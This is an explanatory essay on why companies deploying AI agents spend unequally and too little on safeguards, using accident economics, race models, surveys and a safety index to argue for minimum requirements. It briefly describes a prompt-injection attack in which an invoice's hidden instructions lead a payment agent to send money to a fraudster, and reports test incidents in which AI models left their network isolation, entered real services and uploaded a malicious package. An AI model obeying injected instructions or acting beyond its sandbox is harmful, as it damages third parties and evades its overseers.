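# Why AI deployers differ in the risks they accept, and the case for minimum safeguards

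## What is the case for minimum safeguards, and what do its terms mean?

Organisations of all kinds now use artificial intelligence for work such as answering customers, writing software and paying bills. Some use AI agents, which are systems that take actions, such as changing a record or sending a payment, with little supervision. Within the law, each organisation decides how closely to watch these systems and how much to spend on preventing accidents, and these decisions differ a great deal. One proposal is for governments to set and enforce a minimum level of precaution. The case for this draws on the economics of accidents and on bank regulation. Its central claim is that firms left to themselves will protect other people too little, and that some will protect them far less than others do.

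### Two firms and one agent

Suppose two payment companies license the same AI agent from its developer. The agent can read customers' accounts, pay their bills and move their money. At Firm A, an employee must approve each payment before it goes out, and a log that nobody can alter records everything the agent does. Firm B has neither safeguard, because its managers thought approvals would slow the service and logs would cost more than they were worth. A fraudster then sends customers of both firms an invoice containing hidden instructions for the agent, an attack called prompt injection. The employee at Firm A notices an unfamiliar recipient and rejects the payment. Firm B's agent sends the money, and nobody can later work out which accounts it touched.

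The firms are invented, but products on the market allow both arrangements. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used agents, describes HubSpot's Breeze, a tool businesses use to build their own agents. Whoever sets up a Breeze agent chooses whether its actions need approval. Approval is the default, but agents that start automatically, for instance when a database changes, can run without it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), co-written by a former head of the US regulator of national banks, says that an agent that can only read data in a test environment poses a different risk to a bank than the same product with working credentials. The paper classes moving funds as an irreversible action. A supplier's tests therefore cannot establish how safe an agent is at a particular firm.

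The company that built the agent is a *developer*. Firms A and B are *deployers*, organisations that use an AI system in their products or operations. A developer that runs its own model is also a deployer. The EU's AI Act makes nearly the same distinction. *Article 3* defines a deployer as a person or body using an AI system under its authority, except for personal, non-professional use. The Act calls developers "providers", a term that also covers a company that has someone else build a system and then markets it under its own name.

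Approval and logging are *safeguards*, measures that make harm from an AI system less likely or less severe. Other safeguards include testing, limits on access, monitoring and a way to shut the system off. A log can't stop a payment, but it helps a firm find and limit the damage. A safeguard can exist on paper without working. Hsu and colleagues rate a deployment at a higher level of autonomy, regardless of its settings, if records show that reviewers reflexively accept whatever the agent proposes. Firm A would lose much of its advantage if its employee approved the agent's proposals without reading them.

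*Risk appetite* is the amount of risk an organisation is willing to accept in pursuit of its aims. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) uses the similar term "risk tolerance" and notes that companies often set it implicitly, through their policies and practices. Firm B may never have written its risk appetite down. Its settings don't prove that it has a greater risk appetite than Firm A, because its managers may believe that the agent makes fewer mistakes.

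Suppose the accident at Firm B does $10 million of harm, and the firm pays $4 million of it in refunds and lost business. The other $6 million falls on customers whose rent payments bounce, on their landlords, and on other banks that have to trace the money. This $6 million is an *externality*, a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. The firm's *internalised share*, the fraction of the total harm that it expects to pay for, is 40%. If Firm B then buys an insurance policy that covers the refunds whatever precautions it takes, its share drops further and it has even less reason to add an approval step. This is *moral hazard*, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear part of the loss.

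Firm A's approval rule is company policy, so Firm A can drop it at any time. A *voluntary framework* is a safety policy of this kind, which a company writes and can change on its own. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks for their most advanced models in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) grants that the frameworks are a reasonable starting point, but objects that the developer picks the categories of risk, sets the thresholds and then judges whether its own measures are enough. A *floor* is a minimum level of safeguards that every covered firm must meet, with a penalty for falling short, which takes some of these decisions away from the developer.

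### The argument in five steps

1. A deployer pays for only part of the harm its AI system can do.
2. That part differs from firm to firm, and so do firms' beliefs about the danger and their taste for risk.
3. A firm that expects a rescue expects to pay for even less.
4. Where many firms use the same few models, their failures can coincide.
5. A required minimum may therefore be needed.

Each step can be doubted, and the conclusion needs more than the four premises above it.

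The claim that firms bear only part of the harm has the strongest theoretical support of the five. Bengio and colleagues point out that private companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that it remains unclear how well existing liability law fits AI. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models security breaches. If a firm's own expected loss is p · L, the loss to society is (1 + e) · p · L, where e is the damage to outsiders relative to the firm's loss. The firm bears only 1/(1 + e) of the total, so it may deploy more AI than would be best for everyone. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) takes the extreme case, in which nobody has to pay for failures that slip through unchecked, and concludes that spending on checks falls towards the lowest feasible level. Both results follow from assumptions about who pays, and neither paper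 measures any deployer's actual share of the harm.

Firms also take precautions that no minimum safeguard requires. During one week in October 2026, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab all said that outside AI agents could not move their customers' money, as PYMNTS reported in *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). The threat was real, since customers had been giving their passwords to agents that the banks had never vetted, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026). Bank of America wants a human to approve money leaving an account and is still working out who is liable when an agent authorises a payment. But Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reports that the lenders also worry that agents could move idle deposits into products that pay customers more.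 The episode is good evidence that firms guard against their own losses, but little evidence of how they treat losses that fall on others.

For a broader study, *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan and colleagues surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed 20 teams that had deployed agents. According to the summary in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), 68% of the agents take at most ten steps before a human has to intervene, and practitioners deliberately limit autonomy to keep operations stable. The 2026 paper attributes this caution to the models' unreliability. If so, the caution may fade as agents improve, even if the remaining accidents are no less harmful to outsiders.

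*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) more directly challenges the blanket claim that competition erodes care. Tsoy models one developer selling access to several competing deployers. Competition generally leads the deployers to invest *more* in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and wins business from its rivals. But the developer may invest too little, because it cannot collect the full value of its safety work from its customers. The result does not remove the externality, since the model covers only accidents that cost the deployer money, through lost reputation or regulatory penalties, and Tsoy sets catastrophic risks aside. Bengio and colleagues describe a possible pressure in the opposite direction, in which firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to firms that put speed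 first.

The share differs between firms partly because firms differ in size. If a court orders a start-up with $2 million in assets to pay $10 million in damages, the start-up cannot pay the full amount. Economists call such a firm *judgment-proof*. A large bank with a famous name has far more to lose. Managers also disagree about how likely an accident is, and two who agree on the odds may still differ in how much risk they will accept.

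Surveys find wide differences in practice. ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026) covers more than 3,400 professionals in auditing, security and related fields. Of these, 36% said that humans approve most AI actions beforehand, 26% that humans review selected decisions afterwards, and 11% that humans step in only when alerted, while 20% did not know. More than half (56%) could not say how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident. Deloitte, a consultancy that sells advice on AI governance, surveyed 3,235 business and technology leaders and found that 21% claimed to have mature governance for AI agents.

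Neither survey distinguishes neglect from sensible differences in supervision. An agent that only looks up balances needs less supervision than one that sends money, so some of this variation is appropriate. The case for minimum safeguards depends on a narrower claim, that firms whose agents could do similar harm protect against it unequally. The many "don't know" answers also suggest that part of the problem is ignorance, which a firm can have whatever its risk appetite.

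The claim about rescues rests almost wholly on an analogy with banks, which have received implicit bailouts. An *implicit bailout* is a rescue that no law promises but that firms and investors expect from the government. Nobody would expect one for a small company like Firm B, and for the largest AI companies the expectation is a guess about what a government would do. Even when a rescue is expected, owners still have a strong reason to be careful if the state would compensate customers but let shareholders lose everything.

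Shared models are easier to document. Nearly all of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. The invoice that fools the agent at Firm B may fool it at every other firm that uses the same model and has no approval step. When many organisations fail at the same time from one cause, it is called a *correlated failure*. Bengio and colleagues add that even separately developed models may share weaknesses, because they seem to process information in similar ways. However, Staufer and colleagues note that having so few models lets evaluators concentrate on them, and nine of the 30 agents let the user choose among suppliers. Firms that share a model also need not all suffer the same harm. In the invented case, the agent was fooled at both firms, but only one lost money.

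The conclusion is tentative because someone could accept all of this and still reject minimum safeguards. Such requirements help only if a regulator can identify safeguards that work, check that firms have them, and keep their cost below the harm they prevent. Liability, insurance or a tax might prevent the same harm at lower cost. In Tsoy's model, an enforced minimum raises investment in safety, but a strict one cuts profits and could slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market. Bengio and colleagues note that rules written too early may lock in measures that do not work, while waiting for firm evidence leaves people exposed.

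### Why banks are the usual comparison

Banks are profit-seeking firms that still take risks, though they have a lot to lose from failure. When one fails, part of the cost falls on depositors, borrowers and sometimes taxpayers. Supervisors have collected figures on banks' loans, losses and capital for decades, through several crises, but nobody has similar records for AI deployers. Researchers can use the bank figures to follow the same bank over many years, or to compare banks that could expect government help with banks that could not.

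*Managing Systemic Risks in Tech*, an August 2023 essay from INSEAD Knowledge, lists more similarities between the two industries. Both rely on opaque mathematical models, and the executives who use them often understand little about how they work. In both, a company's size is a poor guide to the danger it poses. Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank fell below the threshold for the strictest US supervision, yet their collapse in 2023 put the wider system at risk. A small company's AI application in critical infrastructure might also create systemic risk.

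The essay also explains where the comparison between banks and AI fails. Financial regulators know what kinds of risk to look for and have data on past crises, but AI had no such history. Bank losses are also mostly financial and eventually appear in the accounts, whereas an AI system can cause harm that no balance sheet records, such as exposing private information. Banks provide strong evidence of how firms behave when others share their losses, but this evidence is only indirect for AI and cannot show how large the effect is there.

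### Floors, ceilings, bans and published plans

One example of a floor is a rule that any agent able to pay out of a customer's account must have human approval and a permanent log, with fines for firms that lack either. Firm A already complies and may go further, for instance by requiring a second approver for large sums. Firm B must change its practice or pay the fines. Hsu and colleagues use "floor" for the pass-or-fail conditions in their proposed assurance document, where a single failure blocks the document however well the agent performs on average. Under a legal floor, too, good service does not make up for a missing safeguard.

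A ceiling sets the most that anyone may require or do. For example, a national law that stopped states or provinces from requiring more than a log would be a ceiling on regulation. Floors and ceilings can coexist, and a floor may become something like a ceiling if firms that used to do more cut back to the required level.

A ban prohibits an activity whatever precautions a firm takes. Citigroup's policy is a private ban, because it forbids any third-party agent to log in to a customer's account, however secure the agent is. Minimum safeguards would allow any agent that met them. In practice, though, safeguards that only the largest companies can afford can work like a ban for the rest.

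A duty to publish a safety plan requires less than any of these. It can expose a firm to criticism from customers, investors and the press, but the firm still decides what goes in the plan. Firm B could comply by announcing that its agent makes payments without approval and keeps no log. The assurance documents that Hsu and colleagues propose go further, because at their higher levels someone tests whether the stated controls exist and work, but the bank and its regulators still choose the controls.

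## Why would a self-interested deployer spend too little on safeguards, and why unequally?

Firm B had no approval step because its managers thought the step would cost more than it was worth. A small mathematical model shows how that judgement can be right for the firm but wrong for everyone else, and why firms running the same agent can reach very different judgements. The numbers in the model illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates of the risk from any real system.

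### How much a firm chooses to spend

Suppose a firm spends s million dollars on safeguards for an AI agent. With no safeguards, the probability of a serious accident is p₀. Spending lowers it to p₀ · exp(−ks), where k measures how well safeguards work. At k = 1, each extra million dollars removes about 63% of the risk that remains, so the first million does far more good than the fourth. An accident does total harm of L million dollars, and the firm expects to pay the share λ of it, its internalised share. Its total expected cost is

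s + λ · L · p₀ · exp(−ks).

A manager who wants to keep this sum as low as possible adds safeguards for as long as the next dollar saves the firm more than a dollar in expected losses. The next dollar saves k · λ · L · p₀ · exp(−ks). Setting that equal to 1 and solving for s gives

s = ln(k · p₀ · λ · L) / k,

where ln is the natural logarithm. If k · p₀ · λ · L is 1 or less, even the first dollar saves the firm no more than it costs, and the firm spends nothing.

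Now let p₀ be 10%, k be 1 and L be $1,000 million, so that an unprotected agent does $100 million of expected harm. For society as a whole λ is 1, because somebody pays for every part of the harm, and the best level of spending is ln 100, or about $4.6 million. Three firms that run this agent but expect to pay different shares choose less:

| Share of the harm the firm pays (λ) | Spending on safeguards | Chance of an accident | Expected harm |
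|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (best for society) | $4.6 million | 0.1% | $1 million |
| 50% | $3.9 million | 0.2% | $2 million |
| 10% | $2.3 million | 1% | $10 million |
| 2% | $0.7 million | 5% | $50 million |

All three managers have calculated correctly. Each firm even has the same expected accident costs, $1 million. The 50% firm has a 0.2% chance of paying $500 million, and the 2% firm has a 5% chance of paying $20 million. A board that considered only its own firm's expected losses would see no difference between the firms.

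The 50% firm spends $0.7 million less on safeguards than it should, which leaves $1 million more in expected harm, a net loss to society of about $0.3 million. For the 2% firm, the net loss is about $45 million. In this model, then, an externality alone does little damage, and most of the loss comes from firms that pay for almost none of the harm.

### What unequal spending costs

Together the three firms spend $6.9 million on safeguards and leave $62 million of expected harm. The 2% firm causes about four fifths of that harm. If the firms split the same $6.9 million equally, each would spend $2.3 million and leave $10 million of expected harm, for a total of $30 million. The unequal split therefore accounts for more than half of the original harm. Moving a dollar from the 50% firm to the 2% firm adds about $2 of expected harm at the first and prevents about $50 at the second, though the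 advantage shrinks as their spending levels converge.

The result depends on diminishing returns. If every dollar removed the same amount of risk whichever firm spent it, it would make no difference how the money was split between firms. Concentrating the money could even remove more risk. Suppose the only useful safeguard costs $3 million and does nothing until it is complete. The 50% firm can afford it out of its $3.9 million, but after an equal split no firm could.

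The share of harm due to inequality also depends on the shape of the curve, and any choice of curve for real AI safeguards is a guess. Tsoy uses a power curve, where risk falls quickly at first and then more slowly than in the model above. If expected harm were $100 million divided by (1 + s), firms with the same three shares would leave about $116 million of harm, and an equal split of their spending would leave about $77 million. Inequality would then account for a third of the harm instead of half. Tsoy's curve matches one that Gordon and Loeb proposed in 2002 for information security spending, and Tsoy finds much the same behaviour for any smooth curve with diminishing returns.

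Equal spending is also the wrong goal where the stakes differ. If an agent's worst accident would do $20 million of harm and its firm would pay for all of it, the firm spends $0.7 million, which is the right amount. An outsider who saw only the budgets could not tell this firm from the 2% firm, and the surveys of oversight practices have the same problem.

### What lowers a firm's share

A firm may be legally liable for all the harm it causes and still have a very small λ, because it can't lose more than it owns. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, modelled how much care people and firms take in this position. If the harm is $1,000 million, uninsured firms with assets of $500 million, $100 million and $20 million bear 50%, 10% and 2% of it, the same shares as in the table. The same liability rule therefore leads these firms to take very different levels of care.

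A shortage of assets also affects which safeguards a firm buys. Suppose a tamper-proof log would let the firm with $20 million find the damage from an accident early and halve it, from $1,000 million to $500 million. The log would save the victims up to $500 million, but it would save the firm nothing, because the firm goes bankrupt either way. An approval step makes an accident, and therefore bankruptcy, less likely. A firm in this position therefore has some reason to prevent accidents but very little reason to limit the damage they do.

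Such a firm may also run agents that cost society more than they are worth. Shavell (2005) finds that people who could cause more harm than their assets would cover take too little care and engage in the risky activity too often. The model concerns individuals, but Shavell expects many of its conclusions to hold for firms. In the example above, suppose the agent earns $3 million before the costs of accidents and safeguards. The 2% firm expects to pay $0.7 million for safeguards and $1 million for accidents, so it runs the agent because it expects a profit. But even with ideal safeguards, the agent costs society $5.6 million, so the firm should not run it if the $3 million is all the good it does.

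Even a large company with $100 billion in assets could pay for only 2% of the harm from an accident that does $5 trillion of damage. One expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, gives an extreme case. A developer could earn trillions from AI that automates the economy, but nobody could hold it liable if the same AI led to human extinction, which the expert calls "privatized profits but socialized harms". This is one anonymous opinion about incentives, not evidence of what any developer has done.

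λ also falls when harm can't be traced to the firm that caused it. If victims can identify the responsible firm after only one accident in ten, and it then pays in full, its expected share of the harm is 10%. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect this problem with AI. The developer, the company that built the application, the deployer and the user may all have contributed to a failure, and outsiders lack full information about how companies managed the risk. Some victims have no dealings with the firm. If someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent, the person depicted suffers psychological and social harm that is not included in the cost of developing the product.

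Delay also reduces how much of a loss a firm counts. A firm that discounts the future at 15% a year counts a loss ten years away at about a quarter of its size, and a manager who expects to leave before then may ignore it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites economic theory that firms invest too little in reducing risk when the consequences of their decisions are far off, though it calls the empirical evidence scarce. A firm that expects a government rescue would count even less of the loss.

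### Optimists and firms with little to lose

A firm can also underspend because it underestimates the danger. In the formula for s, the probability p₀ and the share λ appear only as a product, so underestimating p₀ reduces spending as much as lowering λ by the same factor. For example, a firm might be liable for half of the harm but believe that an unprotected agent has a 0.4% chance of an accident, when the true figure is 10%. It would spend ln(0.004 × 0.5 × 1,000) = ln 2, or $0.7 million, the same as a firm that knows the true risk but would pay for only 2% of the harm.

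Both firms leave $50 million of expected harm, but they respond differently to remedies. If a court made each firm pay for all the harm it caused, the well-informed firm would raise its spending to $4.6 million. The optimist would raise its spending only to $1.4 million, because it still thinks an accident very unlikely. Good evidence about the risk would move the optimist to $3.9 million but wouldn't change the other firm's spending. A tax on expected harm also works less well when the regulator cannot tell what each firm believes.

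A regulator can't tell from a low safeguard budget whether a firm's managers are callous or mistaken, or whether the firm is short of assets. If it guesses wrong, it may choose a remedy that has almost no effect.

Competition can raise the effective price of safeguards. Suppose each dollar a firm spends on testing also loses it a dollar in sales, because faster rivals win customers while it tests. Safeguards then cost twice as much, which has the same effect on spending as halving λ. The 10% firm would cut its spending from $2.3 million to $1.6 million. But competition can also make accidents more expensive for the firm that has them, which is the main argument for trusting self-interest.

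### The case that self-interest works

An accident costs a firm more than the damages a court awards, because it also drives away customers and attracts regulators' attention. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* warns about competition, but it also says that in the long run, damage to users' trust and to the company's reputation may create stronger incentives for safety than short-term pressure suggests. The spending model makes this argument more persuasive than it first appears, because very little of the problem remains if reputation makes the firm bear even half of the harm (λ = 1/2).

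The threat of losing its reputation can even lead a firm to spend more on safeguards than is best for society. When customers move to a rival after an accident, the rival gains the business that the firm loses. The firm therefore pays to prevent a loss that is partly a transfer for the economy as a whole. A similar mechanism explains Tsoy's finding that competing deployers invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's profit.

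Tsoy considers something like a group of travel agencies that use the same chatbot. The chatbot saves them money but occasionally gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which costs the agency money. The developer first decides how much safety training to give the model. Each agency then bargains with the developer over the fee, decides how much further training to pay for, and finally competes with the others for customers. The developer doesn't pay for accidents directly, but it still has a reason to make the model safer, because a safer model is worth more to the agencies and the developer can charge a higher fee for it.

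When the developer does more safety work, the agencies do less, but the total never falls. With enough agencies, the developer may do so much that the agencies do none, since one round of its training benefits all of them. Which side is legally responsible also matters little, because if a regulator moves part of the existing liability from the agencies to the developer, the developer recovers the cost through higher fees and the level of safety stays the same.

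Tsoy's finding about competition compares rivals with the same firms acting together to maximise their joint profit. Adding more rivals, however, can lower total investment in safety, because competition also shrinks the profits that pay for it. The joint-profit benchmark leaves out direct harm to consumers beyond what the firms pay in fines. When Tsoy includes this harm in an appendix, the best level of investment usually rises if safety training can prevent most of the harm. Deployers may therefore invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profit, but still less than the public needs.

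Several other assumptions limit what the model can show about real deployers. It covers only errors that become rarer with more training data. It assumes that no firm gains a large enough advantage from AI to drive its rivals out of the market. In the main version, the firms are identical and choose the same level of safety, so the unequal spending in the table cannot arise.

Another appendix drops the assumption of identical firms. Each firm's safety target then depends on what accidents cost it and on how sensitive its profits are to its costs. A firm that loses little from an accident sets a low target, much as in the spending model. The developer's training partly makes up for low targets, because each firm ends up with the higher of its own target and the level the developer has already supplied. The firms with the lowest targets gain the most. But the developer can raise safety only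 where training can improve it. It cannot review each payment before the money leaves a customer's account, so deployers still differ in safeguards like Firm A's approval step.

### When being first matters more

A firm's incentives change if deploying early gives it a lasting advantage. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each have a new AI system and do not know whether it is safe. Each firm can deploy immediately or test its system for one period before deciding. If one firm deploys early and its system proves safe, that firm keeps more than half of the market after the other enters.

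A numerical case worked out from their formulas shows the trap. Let the chance that the systems are unsafe be 55%, and suppose they share every flaw, so that both are safe or both are unsafe. A safe system earns a total profit of 1 per period, an unsafe one costs a total of 1 in liability, and testing always reveals the truth. An early firm keeps 80% of the market. The firms' expected profits are then:

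| | Rival waits and tests | Rival deploys at once |
|---|---|---|
| Firm waits and tests | 0.225 | 0.09 |
| Firm deploys at once | 0.26 | 0.175 |

Each firm earns more by deploying at once, whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore skip a fully informative test, and each earns 0.175 when it could have earned 0.225. These losses fall on the firms themselves and do not include harm to outsiders. Choi and colleagues find that this race to the bottom becomes more likely as the head start grows more valuable and as the two systems become more alike.

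In their model, firms can also be too cautious. When testing reveals little, each firm may wait for the other to go first so that it can learn from the other's mistakes, and fewer firms then deploy than would maximise their joint profit. A firm that decides alone when to deploy also does not always need to pay for all the harm. It ignores part of the harm, but it also ignores the benefits that its customers enjoy and do not pay for. If those benefits are as large as its profit, liability for half of the harm gives it the right incentive. This reasoning applies to the decision to deploy. It does not justify spending too little on a safeguard that takes nothing away from customers, which is the case in the spending model.

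*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of a catastrophe that would hit everyone. If the industry's total resources stay the same but more firms share them, more of the total goes to speed and the risk rises. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has become a losing bet on average. Dziuda explains in a 2026 article from UChicago Harris, the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a firm that drops out would still suffer the catastrophe, so it may as well try to win.

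More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. They also make the race safer if the number of firms is below the critical number, and more dangerous if it is above. If a firm can credibly promise to go slowly, its rivals will slow down too, and all of them may gain. A safety policy that the firm can rewrite next month is not a very credible promise.

These results differ from Tsoy's because the models describe different accidents. In Tsoy's model, a firm that has an accident loses customers to its rivals, so competition gives firms a reason to be careful. In the AGI race, a catastrophe hits careful and careless firms alike, and safety work slows a firm down while others pursue the prize. Competition therefore protects people best where an accident is visible, traceable and costly mainly to the firm that caused it. These conditions nearly hold for a travel agency's chatbot, but not for an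 agent whose errors harm strangers months later.

The risk of a shared catastrophe can also lead firms to choose equal safeguards. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, lets rivals differ in how much they value winning, and finds that in every stable outcome they all choose the same level of restraint. The firm that values winning most determines which levels are possible. Only the least careful firm affects the chance of disaster, so a firm that is more careful than its rivals lowers its chance of winning without making anyone safer. It therefore relaxes until it matches them. Under these conditions, a survey of safeguards would find no differences between firms, but the uniform level could still be far too low.

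The two race models, both of which Polborn worked on, give opposite results on how the number of firms affects danger. In the 2025 model, danger is greatest with two rivals, because with more of them a little extra recklessness is less likely to decide who wins. In the AGI model, more firms increase the danger because they move a fixed pool of resources towards speed. A regulator could not decide from these papers whether to break up the industry or consolidate it.

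Most deployers are not racing for a prize of this kind. If Firm B's agent sends a customer's money to a fraudster, Firm A's customers keep theirs, so Firm A still benefits from its own approval step. The spending model fits this situation better, and differences between firms persist. The two situations can overlap, though. Choi and colleagues point out that an AI agent that has learned a user's habits and preferences is hard to replace, and a deployer that expects to lock in customers this way has a reason to launch before testing is complete.

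### How little direct evidence exists

None of these models contains data on what deployers spent or what accidents cost them. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* states that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, and it draws on other industries instead. Firms in highly competitive markets tend to spend too little on safety when a product is expensive to create, cheap to supply to one more customer, and more valuable the more people use it. The report places general-purpose AI in this group. GPT-4 cost an estimated $40 million to train, while one query is thought to cost a few cents. The report also cites some early airlines with thin profit margins that cut corners on safety procedures to keep fares competitive.

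The comparison is reasonable for developers but weaker for a payment company or travel agency that rents a model, since such a firm doesn't pay to train it and may gain little from being the largest user.

The 2026 edition adds few direct observations. Bengio and colleagues note that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that evidence on whether these work in the long run is limited. The evidence for the direction of the problem therefore comes from economic theory and the record of other industries, and the size of the problem among AI deployers is unknown. To estimate λ for even one deployer, a researcher would need a record of its accidents and of who paid for them. According to Bengio and colleagues, incident reporting is still too sparse to show how much current practices reduce risk, or how consistently companies follow them.

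## How unequal are safeguards among AI companies, and do voluntary frameworks narrow the gap?

No AI company publishes the share of accident costs it expects to pay, but many publish some of the steps they take to prevent accidents. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses this information to grade nine leading developers, all of which also run their own models. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI.

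For the summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence up to June 3 on 37 indicators in six areas, including tests for dangerous capabilities, protection for whistleblowers and plans for controlling very advanced AI. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades. An A+ counts as 4.3, a C as 2.0 and an F as 0.

| Company | Overall score | Grade for safety framework | Has published a framework | Answered the institute's survey |
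|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | C- | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | No | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | No | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | No | No |

Anthropic scored more than two full letter grades higher than Mistral, but even Anthropic got only a C+. The three lowest-ranked companies, one each from the United States, China and France, failed overall.

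Companies' grades differ most in governance and accountability, where they range from B to F. They differ least in existential safety, which covers preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities and escape human control. The best grade there is a D+, and six of the nine companies got an F. Polborn's model predicts that companies will be uniformly lax in this way when a catastrophe would hurt them all, however careful each had been. But the low grades may also reflect how little anyone knows about controlling such systems.

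Since the winter edition, Meta has climbed from sixth to fourth after publishing a more detailed framework and running more tests. xAI has dropped from fourth to seventh. The reviewers criticised it over large gaps in its testing and reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of minors. But part of xAI's fall may come from changes in the evidence. The institute added indicators on military use and on the handling of serious incidents, and for the first time xAI declined to answer the survey.

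### What the grades can't show

The grades mostly measure published policies and practices. The institute acknowledges that it cannot check companies' claims and has to assume official reports are true. It also has trouble telling a company with weak safeguards from one that has good safeguards but doesn't disclose them. The four companies that did not answer its survey took the last four places, and answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators. Another indicator, whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, measures the company's opinions more than its precautions.

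Mistral objects that the method penalises models like its own, which customers can download and fit with whatever controls they need. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports this objection and notes that the institute and several of the reviewers have long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator, so a panel with other priorities might have ranked the companies differently. Those priorities would have had to be very different to swap the companies at the top and bottom of the ranking.

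The index includes some outcomes, such as safety benchmark results and publicly reported incidents, but not accident rates, meaning accidents for a given amount of use. A company with few users, or one that rarely examines its logs, may therefore look safer than it is.

A high grade does not guarantee that a company's safeguards will work, as Anthropic's record shows. In July and August 2026, after the index closed, the company reviewed more than 141,000 runs of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which its models had reached real systems outside the test. The Beijing newspaper 北京商报, in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), attributes the incidents to faulty network isolation during tests at outside partners. The models scanned public internet addresses and entered real services, and one uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software. Two of the affected companies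 noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) brings the total to four.

Three incidents in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000. This is closer to an accident rate than anything in the index, but it comes from tests in which the models had instructions to attack something, so it is weak evidence about ordinary use. The figure also exists only because Anthropic looked for incidents. If disclosed incidents counted heavily against a company, it could best protect its reputation by searching less.

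### How far ordinary deployers differ

The index leaves out the payment companies, hospitals and retailers that build their services on other firms' models. Much of the evidence about them comes from consultancies. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* surveyed about 500 organisations between December 2025 and January 2026 on their strategy, risk management, data, governance and control of AI agents. McKinsey turned the answers into a maturity score with four levels, from basic practices to a comprehensive programme.

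The organisations' average score was 2.3. Only about a third reached level 3 or higher in strategy, in governance or in control of agents. Organisations with a team clearly responsible for the safe use of AI averaged 2.6, compared with 1.8 where nobody was clearly responsible. Technology, media and telecommunications companies and financial firms scored highest.

For almost every kind of risk, more organisations considered it relevant than were working to reduce it, so ignorance of the danger can't fully explain weak safeguards. The firms may expect others to bear the loss, or they may not know what to do. Nearly 60% named gaps in knowledge and training as the main obstacle.

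The average had risen from 2.0 a year earlier, but the two figures are hard to compare. The earlier one comes from McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey*, which covered more than 750 leaders and scored four areas. The new survey had fewer respondents and added agent controls as a fifth area. Agent controls were among the weakest areas, so adding them probably lowered the average. The change in respondents could have raised or lowered it.

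Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) reports that 21% of surveyed leaders claimed mature governance of AI agents, by which Deloitte means clear limits on what agents may decide alone, live monitoring, and a record of everything they do. On risk and governance of AI in general, 30% of the leaders considered their organisations highly prepared, and 27% considered them slightly prepared or unprepared.

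When Deloitte ran the survey, in August and September 2025, only 23% of the companies used agents even moderately, so many of those without mature governance had few agents to govern. The 21% figure therefore doesn't show how many companies had the dangerous combination of heavy use and weak controls, and Deloitte doesn't report that number. It could grow quickly, because 74% of the companies expected to use agents at least moderately within two years. In follow-up interviews, some leaders said AI models had gone into operation without formal oversight, and one had discovered that the organisation had no list of the AI tools it was running.

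Grant Thornton, an accounting and consulting firm, asked 950 respondents in 2026 how confident they were that they could pass an independent audit of their AI governance. Respondents at companies that had fully integrated AI were ten times as likely to feel very confident as those at companies still running pilots. None of the 28 respondents at the earliest stage of adoption felt very confident.

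All of these figures are self-reported, and the firms that collected them sell advice on the problem the figures describe. McKinsey chose respondents who were responsible for, or expert in, AI governance, risk or investment, so many were rating their own work. Some of its findings may also be partly circular. Governance is one of the five scored areas, so an organisation may score higher simply for having put someone in charge. McKinsey found that organisations spending $25 million or more on responsible AI had higher scores and larger profits from AI, and concluded that the spending creates value. But large, well-run companies can afford to spend more and would probably profit more anyway.

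The surveys are even weaker evidence on accidents. About 8% of the organisations told McKinsey they had had an AI incident, the same as a year earlier, but a company that keeps no log, like Firm B, might answer "no" even after a year with several incidents.

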